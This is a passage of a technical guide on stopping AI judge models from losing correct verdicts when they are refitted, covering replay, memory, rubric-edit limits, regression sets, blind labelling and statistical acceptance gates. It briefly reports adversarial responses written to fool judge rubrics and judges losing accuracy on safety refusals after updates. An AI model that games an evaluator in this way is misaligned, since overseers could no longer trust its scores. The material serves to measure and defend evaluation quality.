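| Periodic fine-tuning | 560 | 115 | 87.6% | 57 | 22 | 92.8% |
| VERA | 660 | 240 | 86.7% | 72 | 47 | 91.7% |

Fine-tuning made the judge call fewer cases critical. It missed more of the critical cases but raised far fewer false alarms. Its accuracy rose on both sets and was higher than VERA's on each.

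A shifted threshold could produce this pattern even if the judge could still tell critical cases from others as well as before. Critical cases made up about 29% of the earlier set and 11% of the later one. If they were also rare in the four batches, a judge trained on those batches would learn to call cases critical less often. A team could check this by lowering the probability at which the fine-tuned judge calls a case critical. If it then caught 660 of the earlier critical cases with no more than 250 false alarms, it would have kept its earlier ability to tell the cases apart. The published results don't include this comparison.

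At least 100 correct verdicts on earlier critical cases became wrong, and a company that relied on them would notice whatever the cause. But the remedy depends on the cause. Setting a new threshold takes almost no work, while replay needs stored cases and another training run.

The comparison between VERA and fine-tuning was also uneven. VERA gives missed critical cases triple weight, which moves the threshold in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning used twice VERA's learning rate, which probably moved the judge further from the original. VERA caught 15 more of the later critical cases than fine-tuning did but raised 25 more false alarms, so it is the better judge if missing a critical case is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems likely in an audit.

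The comparison with the judge before the updates is better evidence for VERA. On later cases, VERA caught 7 more critical cases and raised 10 fewer false alarms, which a shifted threshold alone would be unlikely to achieve. On earlier cases the two performed about equally, but nobody has published case-by-case counts of negative flips. Results were similar for the 14-billion-parameter (14B) judge, whose recall on earlier cases fell from 82.6% to 76.6% with fine-tuning and rose to 85.3% with VERA.

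### Which parts of VERA helped

Xu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of VERA in the 8B judge, with one training run for each version.

| Version | Earlier cases: recall | Later cases: recall | Later cases: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VERA | 86.0% | 72.7% | 66.1% |
| Randomly chosen replay cases | 85.0% | 69.7% | 63.0% |
| No replay | 78.7% | 61.6% | 63.9% |
| No extra correction of wrong verdicts | 79.1% | 58.6% | 63.0% |

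Replay adds about 7 points of recall on earlier cases, and replaying randomly chosen cases achieves 6 of them. On later cases, choosing what to replay with VERA's reliability score caught three more of the 99 critical cases than choosing at random. Another training run could easily reverse a difference that small. A team trying replay can reasonably start with random cases and leave the reliability score for later. The experiments don't show how much the divergence penalty contributed, because every version included it.

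### The safety verdicts that VERA lost

Outsiders can't check the auditing results because the data are private. In the public experiments, the judges first learned from the JudgeLM dataset, then from five batches of human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. VERA had the best average score on all four of the main public benchmarks, but its margin varied widely. The 14B judge scored 70.2% on a test with deliberately misleading answers, against 57.1% for the best alternative, while the 8B judge led by only 57.2% to 57.1% on a test of objective correctness.

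Both judges became much less accurate on the safety questions in a fifth benchmark, RewardBench 2, where the judge must pick the best of four responses. The 8B judge fell from 81.4% before the Arena updates to 50.4% after them, and the 14B judge fell from 81.1% to 57.3%. Another way of training on the same Arena preferences lowered the two judges' scores only to about 76% and 75%. Both VERA judges improved in the other five categories, so the 14B judge's average rose slightly, from 67.1% to 67.4%, and a team that looked only at the average would have missed the drop in safety.

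The judges lost their earlier advantage on questions where the best response was a refusal. VERA replayed JudgeLM cases during these updates, but neither the JudgeLM data nor the Arena data had a dedicated safety component.

The team then repaired the judges in 24 training steps, using 300 labelled RewardBench 2 questions chosen by how surprising they were. This raised the 8B judge's accuracy on separate safety questions from 49.6% to 86.9%, compared with 80.6% when the 300 questions were chosen at random. The quick recovery suggests that the judge had learned to mark refusals down but could still tell a good one from a bad one, though this is a guess. The repair lowered accuracy on another benchmark by 1.2 points for the 8B judge and 2.0 points for the 14B judge. It also depended on someone first testing the judges on safety and noticing that their accuracy had dropped.

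### A fixed list of permitted edits

A team that uses a commercial model usually can't change its weights, but it can limit how the rubric is edited. In *PReMISE*, a language model receives a criterion with examples of the judge's correct, wrong and unstable scores, and may propose only seven kinds of edit. The examples below apply these edits to the dose rule.

| Permitted edit | Example |
|---|---|
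| Limit when the criterion applies | Use this only if the reply states a dose. |
| Name something that earns no credit | Give no credit for a general warning to read the label. |
| Cap the score | Score at most 3 out of 10 if the dose is too high for the patient's age. |
| Split the criterion | Score "the dose is on a label" and "the dose suits the patient" separately. |
| Replace an abstract term with something observable | Change "safe dose" to "no more than the label gives for this age". |
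| Add an example of a misleadingly good response | Show the adult label dose given for a small child. |
| Stop strengths from offsetting a failure | A clear explanation can't make up for an unsafe dose. |

In the scored checklist, added criteria had diluted the one about age. Either the cap or the last edit would have kept the child's reply failing. A revised criterion can have at most 150 words and can't refer to a particular prompt. The system keeps the revision only if it does better on separate development cases.

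The edits were meant to make the judge harder to fool. An attacking model wrote responses designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and another model checked whether they did. The average success rate of these attacks across four datasets fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. These rates are approximate, because in a sample, human annotators agreed with only 73% of the violations the checking model reported. Agreement between different judge models barely changed.

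On held-out pairs of responses, the edited rubrics predicted which one people preferred 64.9% of the time, compared with 65.0% before editing. The edits therefore made almost no difference to ordinary verdicts. A separate step raised accuracy to 68.6% by choosing criteria that more often favoured the response people preferred, without rewriting any of them. The main results include no version with unrestricted edits, so they don't show whether the fixed list helped.

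### Corrections in a memory

Databricks' MemAlign stores corrections as general guidelines and individual examples. A language model turns an expert's comments into the guidelines, such as judging a request's safety by its intent and not just its language. The examples are especially ones the judge got wrong. In the company's tests, the judge saw all the guidelines and five retrieved examples for each new case. If an expert's standard changes, the team can delete or overwrite the old record.

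Databricks compared MemAlign with three automatic prompt optimisers, which search for better wording by scoring candidate prompts on labelled cases. The tests covered answer correctness, faithfulness to a source, safety, preferences and fine-grained criteria. Each judge learned from up to 50 cases, and Databricks then tested it on those cases and on unseen ones.

MemAlign often exceeded 90% on the cases it had learned from, while the other methods often levelled off between 70% and 90%. On unseen cases, it did better than the other methods on answer correctness and about the same on the rest. Learning from up to 50 cases cost about $0.03 and took 40 seconds, compared with $1 to $5 and 9 to 85 minutes for the optimisers.

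Databricks presents the high score on seen cases as evidence of protection against regression, meaning the return of errors that had been fixed. But retrieval alone could produce that score, because the stored example most similar to a seen case is the case itself, and the judge can copy its verdict. Databricks doesn't say whether it excluded the stored case when it tested seen cases. Xu and colleagues did exclude it when they compared retrieval with VERA.

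A fairer test would remove one case from the memory, rebuild the guidelines without it, and then ask for a verdict on that case. Doing this for all 50 cases would cost about $1.50 at the company's prices and take a little over half an hour. The ability to copy earlier verdicts is still useful if identical replies recur, as they might with a chatbot that often gives the same answer about painkillers, but it is little evidence of how the judge will handle a slightly different reply.

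A memory can also change verdicts that nobody corrected. Xu and colleagues tested a retrieval system that left the 8B judge's weights unchanged and showed the judge the three most similar cases from the feedback batches. Recall on earlier cases fell from 85.8% to 82.0%, so the judge missed about 30 critical cases that it used to catch. With the 14B judge, however, retrieval had the highest F1 of any method on later cases, at 70.8% compared with 69.1% for VERA.

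### Updating only where the judge contradicts itself

In *Becoming Experienced Judges*, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025) keep most of the judge's verdicts and let it learn from the remaining cases without human labels. The judge compares two answers to a question about an image twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. If it prefers the same answer both times, the verdict stands. If not, the model uses a general prompt to write instructions for that case. The judge uses these instructions to reach a verdict and comments on its own reasoning. After every four cases, the model revises the general prompt based on the comments.

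The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 on two benchmarks and counted a case as correct only if the judge was right in both orders.

| Judge | Benchmark 1 (VL-RewardBench) | Benchmark 2 (Multimodal RewardBench) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 52.9% | 74.7% | 1.0 |
| Learning from every case | 64.6% | 72.7% | 10.9 |
| Learning only from contradictory cases | 64.8% | 80.8% | 3.9 |

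On the second benchmark, learning from every case made the judge worse, whereas selective learning improved it. Selective learning can't lower this score because it uses the learned prompt only when the original judge gives different verdicts in the two orders. Cases that the judge got right in both orders therefore keep their verdicts.

The same design does not correct mistakes that the judge makes consistently. On the first benchmark, the original judge contradicted itself on 20% of cases but was consistently wrong on 27%, so the design missed the larger group of errors. Human corrections are most valuable on these cases, because nothing in the judge's own behaviour reveals them. The design also can't be applied directly to pass/fail evaluators, which have no answer order to reverse. Jwa and colleagues expect the approach to extend to them, but a team would need another sign of uncertainty,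 such as different verdicts on repeated runs.

### What each method protects and costs

| Method | Earlier verdicts it helps keep | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Those on cases like the replayed ones | Kinds of case missing from the memory | Labelled earlier cases and training |
| Divergence penalty | Those on any case included in training, labelled or not | Also preserves old mistakes | Training, plus predictions from the old model |
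| Weight interpolation | The old model's verdicts in general | Can undo part of the correction | Retraining once, and selection cases to choose the blend |
| Permitted edits | None in particular, but it limits what an edit can do | Any verdict can still change | Model calls to propose and test edits |
| Memory | Corrected cases, if retrieval finds them | Can change verdicts on similar cases | Up to a second more per verdict in MemAlign |
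| Selective updating | Those on which the judge agrees with itself | Never fixes consistent mistakes | About four times the computation with GPT-4.1 |

The direct counts of negative flips come from image and text classifiers. For LLM judges, the published results are recall, accuracy or agreement with people's preferences. Replay has the best support among the methods for judges because it clearly improved recall on earlier cases, but the evidence comes from single training runs on private data.

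The methods also differ in whether they would have preserved the correct verdict on the child's reply in the dose example. The old rule correctly failed that reply, so nobody corrected the verdict, and a memory of corrections would not contain it. Replay would help only if someone had labelled that reply or a similar one. Selective updating would keep the verdict if the judge had judged the reply consistently. The divergence penalty could preserve the verdict even if no person had read the reply, but the team would have to include the reply in training and be able to change the judge's weights.

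## Building and maintaining a regression set

None of these methods guarantees that a refitted rule will still fail the reply giving a small child the adult dose, so the team has to check by running the candidate rule on that reply. A regression set is a stored collection of labelled cases that a team reruns after every refit to detect negative flips.

The idea comes from software regression testing, in which programmers keep the tests a program has passed and rerun them after each change. When they fix a bug, they usually add a test that would fail if the bug came back. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes the same for products built on language models. Its suite contains core tasks and past failures, and runs automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change.

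### Where the comparison with software fails

Ordinary code usually gives the same result each time, but a judge may not. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, rerunning a judge on the same checklist changed up to 3.2% of its answers to individual checks. If 2% of an evaluator's verdicts vary like this, about six of 300 stored cases will change verdict after a refit, even if the refit had no effect. The team should run the current rule several times on each case and record how often it is right. Otherwise it may blame the refit for breaking a case that the old rule got right in only three runs out of five.

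The right verdict may also be open to dispute, whereas programmers can usually look up what a program ought to do. Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring language-model applications, describes a judge that decides whether a customer-support conversation was escalated to a human. In one example, a customer declines a transfer but says he will email the chief executive. One clause of the judge's prompt counts this as an escalation and another excludes it. If a refit changes the verdict on this case, the team learns that its rule contradicts itself, but not that the refit did damage.

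A programmer who changes one function can often rerun only the tests that depend on it. Xie and colleagues point out that neural models don't divide into separate functions, which makes traditional unit tests impractical. A rubric edit that mentions children but not adults can still change verdicts on adults, so the team has to rerun the whole regression set.

### A set for the dose evaluator

The dose evaluator's team might assemble these 550 cases:

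| Part | Cases | Example | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past corrections | 40 | Quotes the label dose to an adult | pass |
| Random sample of correct verdicts | 300 | Describes a medicine and states no dose | pass |
| Extra random sample of correct fails | 135 | States a dose that appears on no label | fail |
| Boundary pairs | 60 (30 pairs) | Gives a small child the adult label dose, or the children's label dose | fail, or pass |
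| Critical cases | 15 | Tells a parent to give a small child twice the label dose | fail |

The team can use past corrections to check whether a later refit has brought back a mistake that an earlier refit fixed. Because past corrections are a biased sample, the team also needs a random sample of verdicts that were already correct. If the evaluator is right 90% of the time, reviewers have to label about 333 replies to find 300 correct verdicts.

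If only 5% of those verdicts are fails, the sample will contain about 15. The team can add 135 more by drawing at random from the replies the evaluator failed and keeping those that reviewers would also fail.

A boundary pair is two replies that differ in one fact and need different verdicts. In the table's example that fact is the dose size, and other pairs could vary whether the dose is on a label or whether the user has been drinking. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which concerns coded legal rules, experts write the test cases and tag them as ordinary, edge or corner cases. The corner cases test chains of exceptions. Similar tags would help the dose team notice that it has only two cases about pregnancy.

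The critical cases are those where the company would not accept an error in exchange for any gain elsewhere. The pharmacist should choose them and keep the list short enough that people take every failure seriously.

A language model can draft cases, but people need to label them. In an experiment from *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, a model wrote test reports with intended verdicts and revised a checklist whenever the judge disagreed. The judge gave the intended verdict on at least 71 of 72 tests in every round, yet the checklist still failed 94% of the reports that were actually correct. The model had written its "correct" reports to its own standard, which included advice the task didn't require.

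### How much a clean result shows

Suppose a candidate breaks a share *r* of all the verdicts that the current rule gets right. One such verdict, drawn at random, survives with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* independent ones all survive with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 cases, the bound is 5.8%, meaning that a candidate with a higher regression rate would have less than a 5% chance of breaking none of them. For larger samples of *n* cases, the bound is close to 3 ÷ *n*.

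| Random cases | Upper bound if none breaks | Upper bound if one breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If the evaluator gives 9,000 correct verdicts a month, a refit that passes a regression set of 50 cases without an error could still break about 520 of those verdicts, and one that passes a set of 300 could still break about 90.

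Many published sets are small by this measure. The ten suites in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), nine of them for legal and commercial document review, have between 9 and 100 cases. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 labelled cases for adjusting a judge, and suggests ten passes and twenty fails so that the judge gets better at catching failures. Ten passes are too few for a regression set, because a refit that makes the judge much stricter can break only the passes, and the team would have just those ten cases to detect it.

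A hand-picked set gives no bound, however large it is. The calculation assumes that each stored case is as likely to break as any other correct verdict, and nobody knows whether that is true of cases someone chose. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 50 to 200 cases chosen to cover known kinds of failure, and says this is enough to detect regressions "with statistical confidence". Such a set may well catch the failures it was built for, but a clean result gives no upper limit on the number of other failures.

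Cases that resemble one another also weaken the bound. In another experiment from *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, 12 simulated cloud systems each had their own checklist for grading security reports. After a language model revised the checklists, no verdict changed on 36 labelled reports from four of the systems. On the other eight systems, the number of passing reports fell from 23 to 17 out of 24 correct ones. Reports on the same system share a checklist, so the 36 reports provide evidence closer to that of four independent cases than of 36. Even if the four systems had been chosen at random, finding no changes on them would only show that the revision had damaged fewer than 53% of systems. The dose team should likewise take at most one reply from each conversation.

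### Faults that affect one kind of reply

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find a fault in a rare category. In the earlier ripple-down example, the exception about small children broke 45 correct verdicts among 10,000 replies. A random sample of 50 replies would have about a one-in-five chance of including any of the 45, and a sample of 300 about a three-in-four chance. A single boundary pair would have revealed the fault, because the exception broke the verdict on every reply of that kind.

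Many faults break only some of the cases in a category. If a fault breaks a fraction *p* of them, and the set contains *m* typical cases from that category, then:

chance that at least one breaks = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

| Cases in the category | Fault breaks 10% | Fault breaks 25% | Fault breaks 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 76% | 97% |
| 10 | 65% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

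Five cases about small children are therefore enough to catch an edit that makes half the verdicts on children wrong, but they would probably miss one that makes a tenth wrong. The team needs 29 cases for a 95% chance of catching the smaller fault.

### Labels from people who haven't seen the verdict

The random sample depends on reviewers confirming that the evaluator was right. If they see its verdict first, they tend to approve it.

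Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this with 410 paid online workers. In the main experiment, workers tagged 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. When workers couldn't see GPT-4's suggested tags, the majority chose 40% of them. When other workers could see them, the majority chose 81% to 87%, whether or not the screen disclosed that the suggestions came from AI.

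GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. The task was subjective, so some of the suggestions may have improved the labels. But when seeing the model's answers raises agreement this much, the agreement is weak evidence that the answers were right. The suggestions also didn't save any time.

Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to interview transcripts. The experts chose 44% of the model's topics when working unaided and 71% when they could see its suggestions. These figures are rough because there were only four experts. Seeing the suggestions also more than doubled their speed, so blind labelling can be much slower. The effect isn't always strong. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining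 in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), student annotators corrected many of a model's wrong suggestions.

Wrong approvals are especially harmful in a regression set. Suppose an evaluator is right on 900 of 1,000 replies, and reviewers approve all 900 along with 60 of its 100 mistakes. About 19 of every 300 approved verdicts will then be wrong, and a candidate evaluator that fixes those 19 will appear to have broken them. Corrections are less suspect because a reviewer has to disagree with the evaluator to make one.

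A blind first label helps only if the team keeps it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged defendants' guilt from witness statements. In the one case where a supposed AI system was wrong, 66% of people who judged before seeing its assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. After the first group saw the wrong assessment and could respond to it, their accuracy fell to 43%, not significantly better than the 34% for people who saw it from the start.

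*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* overstates this research by citing it as showing that people who see a system's assessment first usually agree with it blindly. Only 25 of the 150 accepted the wrong assessment, and most of the others who got the case wrong chose "medium" guilt. People who first saw a correct assessment became more accurate. Showing the verdict can therefore improve labels where the evaluator is right, but it makes them worse where the evaluator is wrong, and the team most needs accurate labels in those cases.

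*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a suitable procedure from Meta. A reviewer and the judge label each conversation independently. If they disagree, a second reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. The team may then correct the label, clarify the guidelines or change the judge. The dose team would also need to mix passed replies in with the extra fails, or reviewers could guess the verdict from the batch.

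The form that reviewers fill in can also affect their labels. In an experiment with 2,784 people, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) found that participants accepted more wrong AI suggestions if rejecting one meant entering the correction themselves. The dose team could ask for a reason with every label, so that agreeing takes as much work as disagreeing.

### Keeping the set useful

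If the team adds ten corrections a week, they will outnumber the rest of the set within a year. Many will be near-copies, such as a dozen complaints about the same painkiller, and the team can keep one or two from each group. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* recommends at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw. The random sample should keep its repeats, because common replies should count for more in an estimate of how many verdicts a refit breaks.

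The random sample also goes out of date. Users start asking about new medicines, and each refit changes which verdicts the judge gets right, so the team needs to draw a new sample from time to time. Luo and Gao test new versions of the judge on a fixed set, but warn that it can't guarantee performance on changing live traffic, and that the team must keep checking the set's labels.

A change of standard can make a case useless for its original purpose, even after someone relabels it. Under the daily-maximum policy, the pharmacist's corrected reply becomes a fail because it omits the maximum, so it no longer tests whether the evaluator accepts label doses. Adding the maximum to the reply would restore the test.

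The regression set can keep cases that the team used for fitting, because losing a correct verdict is a loss wherever the case came from. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* gives an example in which a language model twice revised, without labels, a faithfulness checklist that had been improved with human labels. The damage was clear on the 24 faithful responses used in fitting, where the number passed fell from 19 to 15 and then to 11.

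But a clean result on fitted cases is poor evidence about new ones. In a parallel experiment on conversation summaries, two such revisions changed only one of the 22 consistent summaries used in fitting from pass to fail, but changed ten of 51 others. Trying candidates until one passes also uses the random sample for selection. If five candidates each break 5.8% of correct verdicts independently, there is a 23% chance that at least one will break none of the 50 random cases. The team should therefore keep the random sample away from whoever writes the refits, and draw new cases after using the old ones to choose between candidates.

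## Deciding whether to accept a refit

After running the current and candidate rules on the same labelled cases, the team needs an acceptance gate, a test of whether the candidate should replace the current rule. The simplest gate accepts any candidate with a higher average score. A zero-tolerance gate rejects any candidate with even one negative flip. A paired statistical test accepts a candidate only if its positive flips (wins) outnumber its negative flips (losses) by more than chance would easily explain.

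To compare wins with losses, the team needs a set of cases that can produce both. New corrections can produce only wins, and the regression set's random sample of correct verdicts can produce only losses. To build that sample, reviewers labelled 333 replies and found 33 mistakes. The team can keep those mistakes along with the correct verdicts, which gives it a random sample that can produce both wins and losses.

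Systems that edit agents automatically often use the average score to decide whether to accept an edit. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that patches an agent's prompts, tools and control code. A patch has to raise the score on a small batch of tasks before the system tries it on a larger set. The system records which tasks each patch fixed or broke, and uses this record to plan later patches. However, a patch that fixes four tasks and breaks three still passes the batch test.

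### The argument for zero tolerance

A team might defend zero tolerance like this:

1. The stored labels are right, so a negative flip is a real loss.
2. The refit caused the flip.
3. No improvement elsewhere makes up for losing a correct verdict.
4. The team can revise the candidate until nothing breaks, so rejecting it costs little.

Therefore, the team should reject any candidate with a negative flip.

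The team can make the labels reliable enough with blind labelling and recorded revisions. The premise that no improvement makes up for losing an earlier correct verdict is harder to accept, and is convincing only for the few critical cases, such as a double dose for a small child. If a refit catches 30 unsafe doses that the old evaluator missed but wrongly fails one harmless reply about cough drops, rejecting it would leave all 30 uncaught. Still, users may have learned to rely on the old verdicts, which is a reason to count a loss more heavily than a win.

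A team using ripple-down rules can realistically revise a candidate until it keeps every stored verdict, but a team using a rubric may never find a wording that does.

Zero tolerance also gets stricter as the regression set grows. Suppose the current rule is right on 90% of replies, and a candidate fixes 30% of its mistakes but breaks 1% of its correct verdicts. Accuracy would rise by 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 points. The chance that this candidate breaks none of *n* randomly chosen correct verdicts is 0.99^*n*, which is 61% for 50 cases, 5% for 300 and about 0.004% for 1,000. A team that keeps collecting cases would therefore eventually reject nearly every useful refit.

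Small losses can add up. If each of 20 refits breaks 1% of the surviving correct verdicts, about 18% of the original ones will be gone, unless later refits restore some. The team doesn't need to reject every candidate that breaks a correct verdict to guard against this. It can watch for accumulated losses by comparing each candidate with last year's rule as well as the current one.

### Verdicts that change by chance

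The remaining premise, that the refit caused the flip, is often false because judges vary from run to run. Suppose a judge has a 90% chance of being right on each of 100 cases, and the team runs it twice without changing anything. The chance that the judge is right on a given case the first time and wrong the second is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. On average, the team will see nine apparent negative flips and nine apparent positive ones.

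The chance of seeing no negative flips is 0.91^100, or less than one in 10,000, so a zero-tolerance gate would almost certainly reject an unchanged rule. An average-score gate would accept the unchanged rule about 45% of the time, which is harmless, but it would also accept a worse rule too easily. If the candidate always got two of the 100 cases wrong and was otherwise the same, it would still have the higher score about 29% of the time.

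Real judges are less uniform than this. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on the same comparisons between two answers, with the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, at zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts on 4.9% of comparisons on average. The variation was concentrated in about an eighth of the comparisons, where two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on only 0.13% of comparisons. The cloud service may have reused some stored answers, so the true disagreement rates could be higher.

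If a pass/fail judge varied as much as Gemini did, rerunning an unchanged rule on the 333 labelled replies would produce about eight apparent negative flips. The chance of seeing none would be below one in a thousand, compared with about 80% at Haiku's rate. Rejecting any refit that shows a negative flip is therefore almost workable for a very steady judge. Haiku's steadiness may be unusual, since *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when repeating the same judgment.

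### Repeated runs and majority verdicts

The team can run each rule several times on every case and compare the majority verdicts. For the 100 cases that the judge gets right 90% of the time, the results for an unchanged rule would be:

| Runs per case | Chance that the majority is right | Apparent negative flips | Chance of no negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.0 | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 2.7 | 6% |
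| 5 | 99.1% | 0.8 | 43% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 0.03 | 97% |

Majority verdicts help less on borderline cases. If a judge is right in 60% of runs, the majority of 11 runs is right only 75% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a majority needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability on average, and 15 on the most variable questions. Those tests used close comparisons and a temperature of 1, so a judge with clearer cases and a lower temperature should need fewer runs.

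Comparing majority verdicts can also hide a drop in reliability. Suppose the current rule correctly fails the child's reply in 19 of 20 runs, and the candidate does so in 12 of 20. The majority verdict is the same, but if the deployed evaluator judges each reply once, it will pass a reply like this 40% of the time instead of 5%. For critical cases, the team should compare the number of correct runs or use majority verdicts in production too.

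Rerunning only the cases whose outcomes changed takes less compute. *VERSE*, by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), describes a system that does this for agents. A language model repeatedly edits the prompts, tools and workflow of an agent that fixes software bugs. After each round, the system tests the edited agent on 50 validation tasks, reruns any whose outcome changed, and ignores changes that do not recur.

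Half of the changes did not recur, even though the agent's model was set to choose the likeliest next word at every step. Small differences can grow over an agent's many steps, so a judge that gives one short verdict probably varies less. Across 18 runs of the system, 148 of the changes that recurred were fixes and 134 were breakages.

The near balance is partly due to the lack of a strict gate. In each round, the system adopted the best of up to three candidates, even if it was worse than the version it replaced, and chose among the saved versions only at the end. The counts therefore include the effects of harmful edits that a gate would remove. When the editing model expected an edit to fix a failing training task, the task passed in the next training run only one time in ten.

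The VERSE paper analyses the bias that comes from rerunning only the changed cases. In the 100-case example, the judge has a 10% chance of being wrong again and a 90% chance of being right again, so on average only 0.9 of the nine apparent losses would remain, compared with 8.1 of the nine apparent wins. If the team had run the current rule only once, an unchanged rule would seem to gain about seven points.

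The team can avoid this by rerunning both rules on the changed cases and counting a flip only if both repeat their verdicts. On average, 0.8 losses and 0.8 wins would then remain. This takes about 36 extra judge calls, whereas taking the majority of five runs for both rules takes 800. However, the count will also miss some real flips on unsteady cases.

### The exact McNemar test

Repeated runs reduce random variation, but the team still has to decide how many more wins than losses are enough to justify accepting the refit. McNemar's test uses only the cases where one rule is right and the other is wrong, because the remaining cases don't favour either rule.

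Suppose there are *w* wins and *ℓ* losses, making *m* = *w* + *ℓ* such cases. If the two rules are equally accurate, each of these cases is as likely to be a win as a loss, like a coin toss. The *p*-value is the chance of getting at least *w* heads in *m* tosses:

*p* = [C(*m*, *w*) + C(*m*, *w* + 1) + … + C(*m*, *m*)] ÷ 2^*m*

Here C(*m*, *w*) is the number of ways to choose which *w* of the *m* tosses are heads. With eight wins and no losses, only one of the 256 possible sequences is all heads, so *p* = 1/256 = 0.004. With five wins and three losses, *p* = (56 + 28 + 8 + 1)/256 = 0.36. If the team accepts candidates with *p* below 0.05, it accepts the first candidate and rejects the second, even though both have higher average scores than the current rule.

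VERSE's 148 fixes and 134 breakages give a *p*-value of about 0.22. This is only a rough guide, because the test assumes independent cases and the same tasks recur across runs. Still, the edits as a group were not clearly better than the versions they replaced.

Random variation can hide a real improvement in this test, even though it doesn't favour either side. If a candidate has eight real wins and random variation in the judge's verdicts adds nine wins and nine losses, the total becomes 17 wins and 9 losses, and *p* rises from 0.004 to 0.08. Repeated runs are therefore useful even to a team that no longer requires zero tolerance.

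The test also needs enough changed cases. Even with no losses, a candidate needs at least five wins to get *p* below 0.05, since four wins give *p* = 1/16. A refit aimed at one rare mistake might fix only one or two of the 33 mistakes in the sample, so it would fail the test however well it worked. The team can combine several corrections into one refit, or test this one on extra replies of the relevant kind. The extra replies show whether the refit works on that kind, but the team still needs the random sample to check what it does elsewhere.

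Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) argue in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the exact test is too cautious. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Four wins and no losses would then give *p* = 0.03, and the team could accept the candidate.

### Counting losses more heavily

McNemar's test gives broken and fixed verdicts equal weight. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate that counts each loss λ times as heavily as a win. The gate is designed for agents that edit their own skill document, a file of instructions for doing a task.

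Let *q* be the chance that a case where only one rule is right is a win. Each such case is then worth *q* − λ(1 − *q*) on average. This is above zero only if:

*q* > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the threshold is 1/2, which gives McNemar's test. With λ = 2, it is 2/3, so more than two-thirds of the changed cases must be wins. The *p*-value is then the chance of at least *w* heads from a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time. For eight wins and no losses, *p* = (2/3)^8 = 0.039, so a team using the 0.05 limit would still accept the candidate.

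The table compares the gates on four records, including the 70 positive and 50 negative flips from the earlier 1,000-case example.

| Wins to losses | Higher average | Zero tolerance | Paired test, λ = 1 | Paired test, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | accept | accept | reject (*p* = 0.50) | reject (*p* = 0.67) |
| 8 to 0 | accept | accept | accept (*p* = 0.004) | accept (*p* = 0.039) |
| 5 to 3 | accept | reject | reject (*p* = 0.36) | reject (*p* = 0.74) |
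| 70 to 50 | accept | reject | accept (*p* = 0.04) | reject (*p* = 0.98) |

The SAGE paper's formula has "greater than *w*" where the standard test has "at least *w*". This is probably a misprint, because the paper also gives *p* = 1 when no case changes, which only "at least" produces. Copied as printed, the formula gives *p* = 0 for one win and no losses, so the gate would accept a candidate based on a single case.

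A higher λ makes the gate demand many more wins, especially after a loss:

| λ | Wins needed with no losses | Wins needed with one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 17 | 26 |

SAGE also limits the regression rate, and a limit of zero would amount to zero tolerance. The dose team could set the limit to zero for its 15 critical cases, running the judge on them repeatedly, and use the weighted test on the random sample. This would block an edit that makes the judge pass a double dose for a child, but could still allow one that makes it wrongly fail a single reply about cough drops.

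### SAGE's results on agents

Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with SkillOpt, an existing system that keeps any edit that raises the average score. They tested both on five benchmarks, including mathematics, spreadsheets and questions about office documents, with four language models, for a total of 20 combinations. The same optimiser proposed an equal number of edits for each system.

SkillOpt's regression rates ranged from 2.4% to 45.6%. SAGE's were lower in 19 of the 20 combinations and equal in the remaining one. With the model DeepSeek-V4, for example, SkillOpt's rate was 36.5% on the mathematics benchmark and 42.8% on the office documents, while SAGE's was 0% on both.

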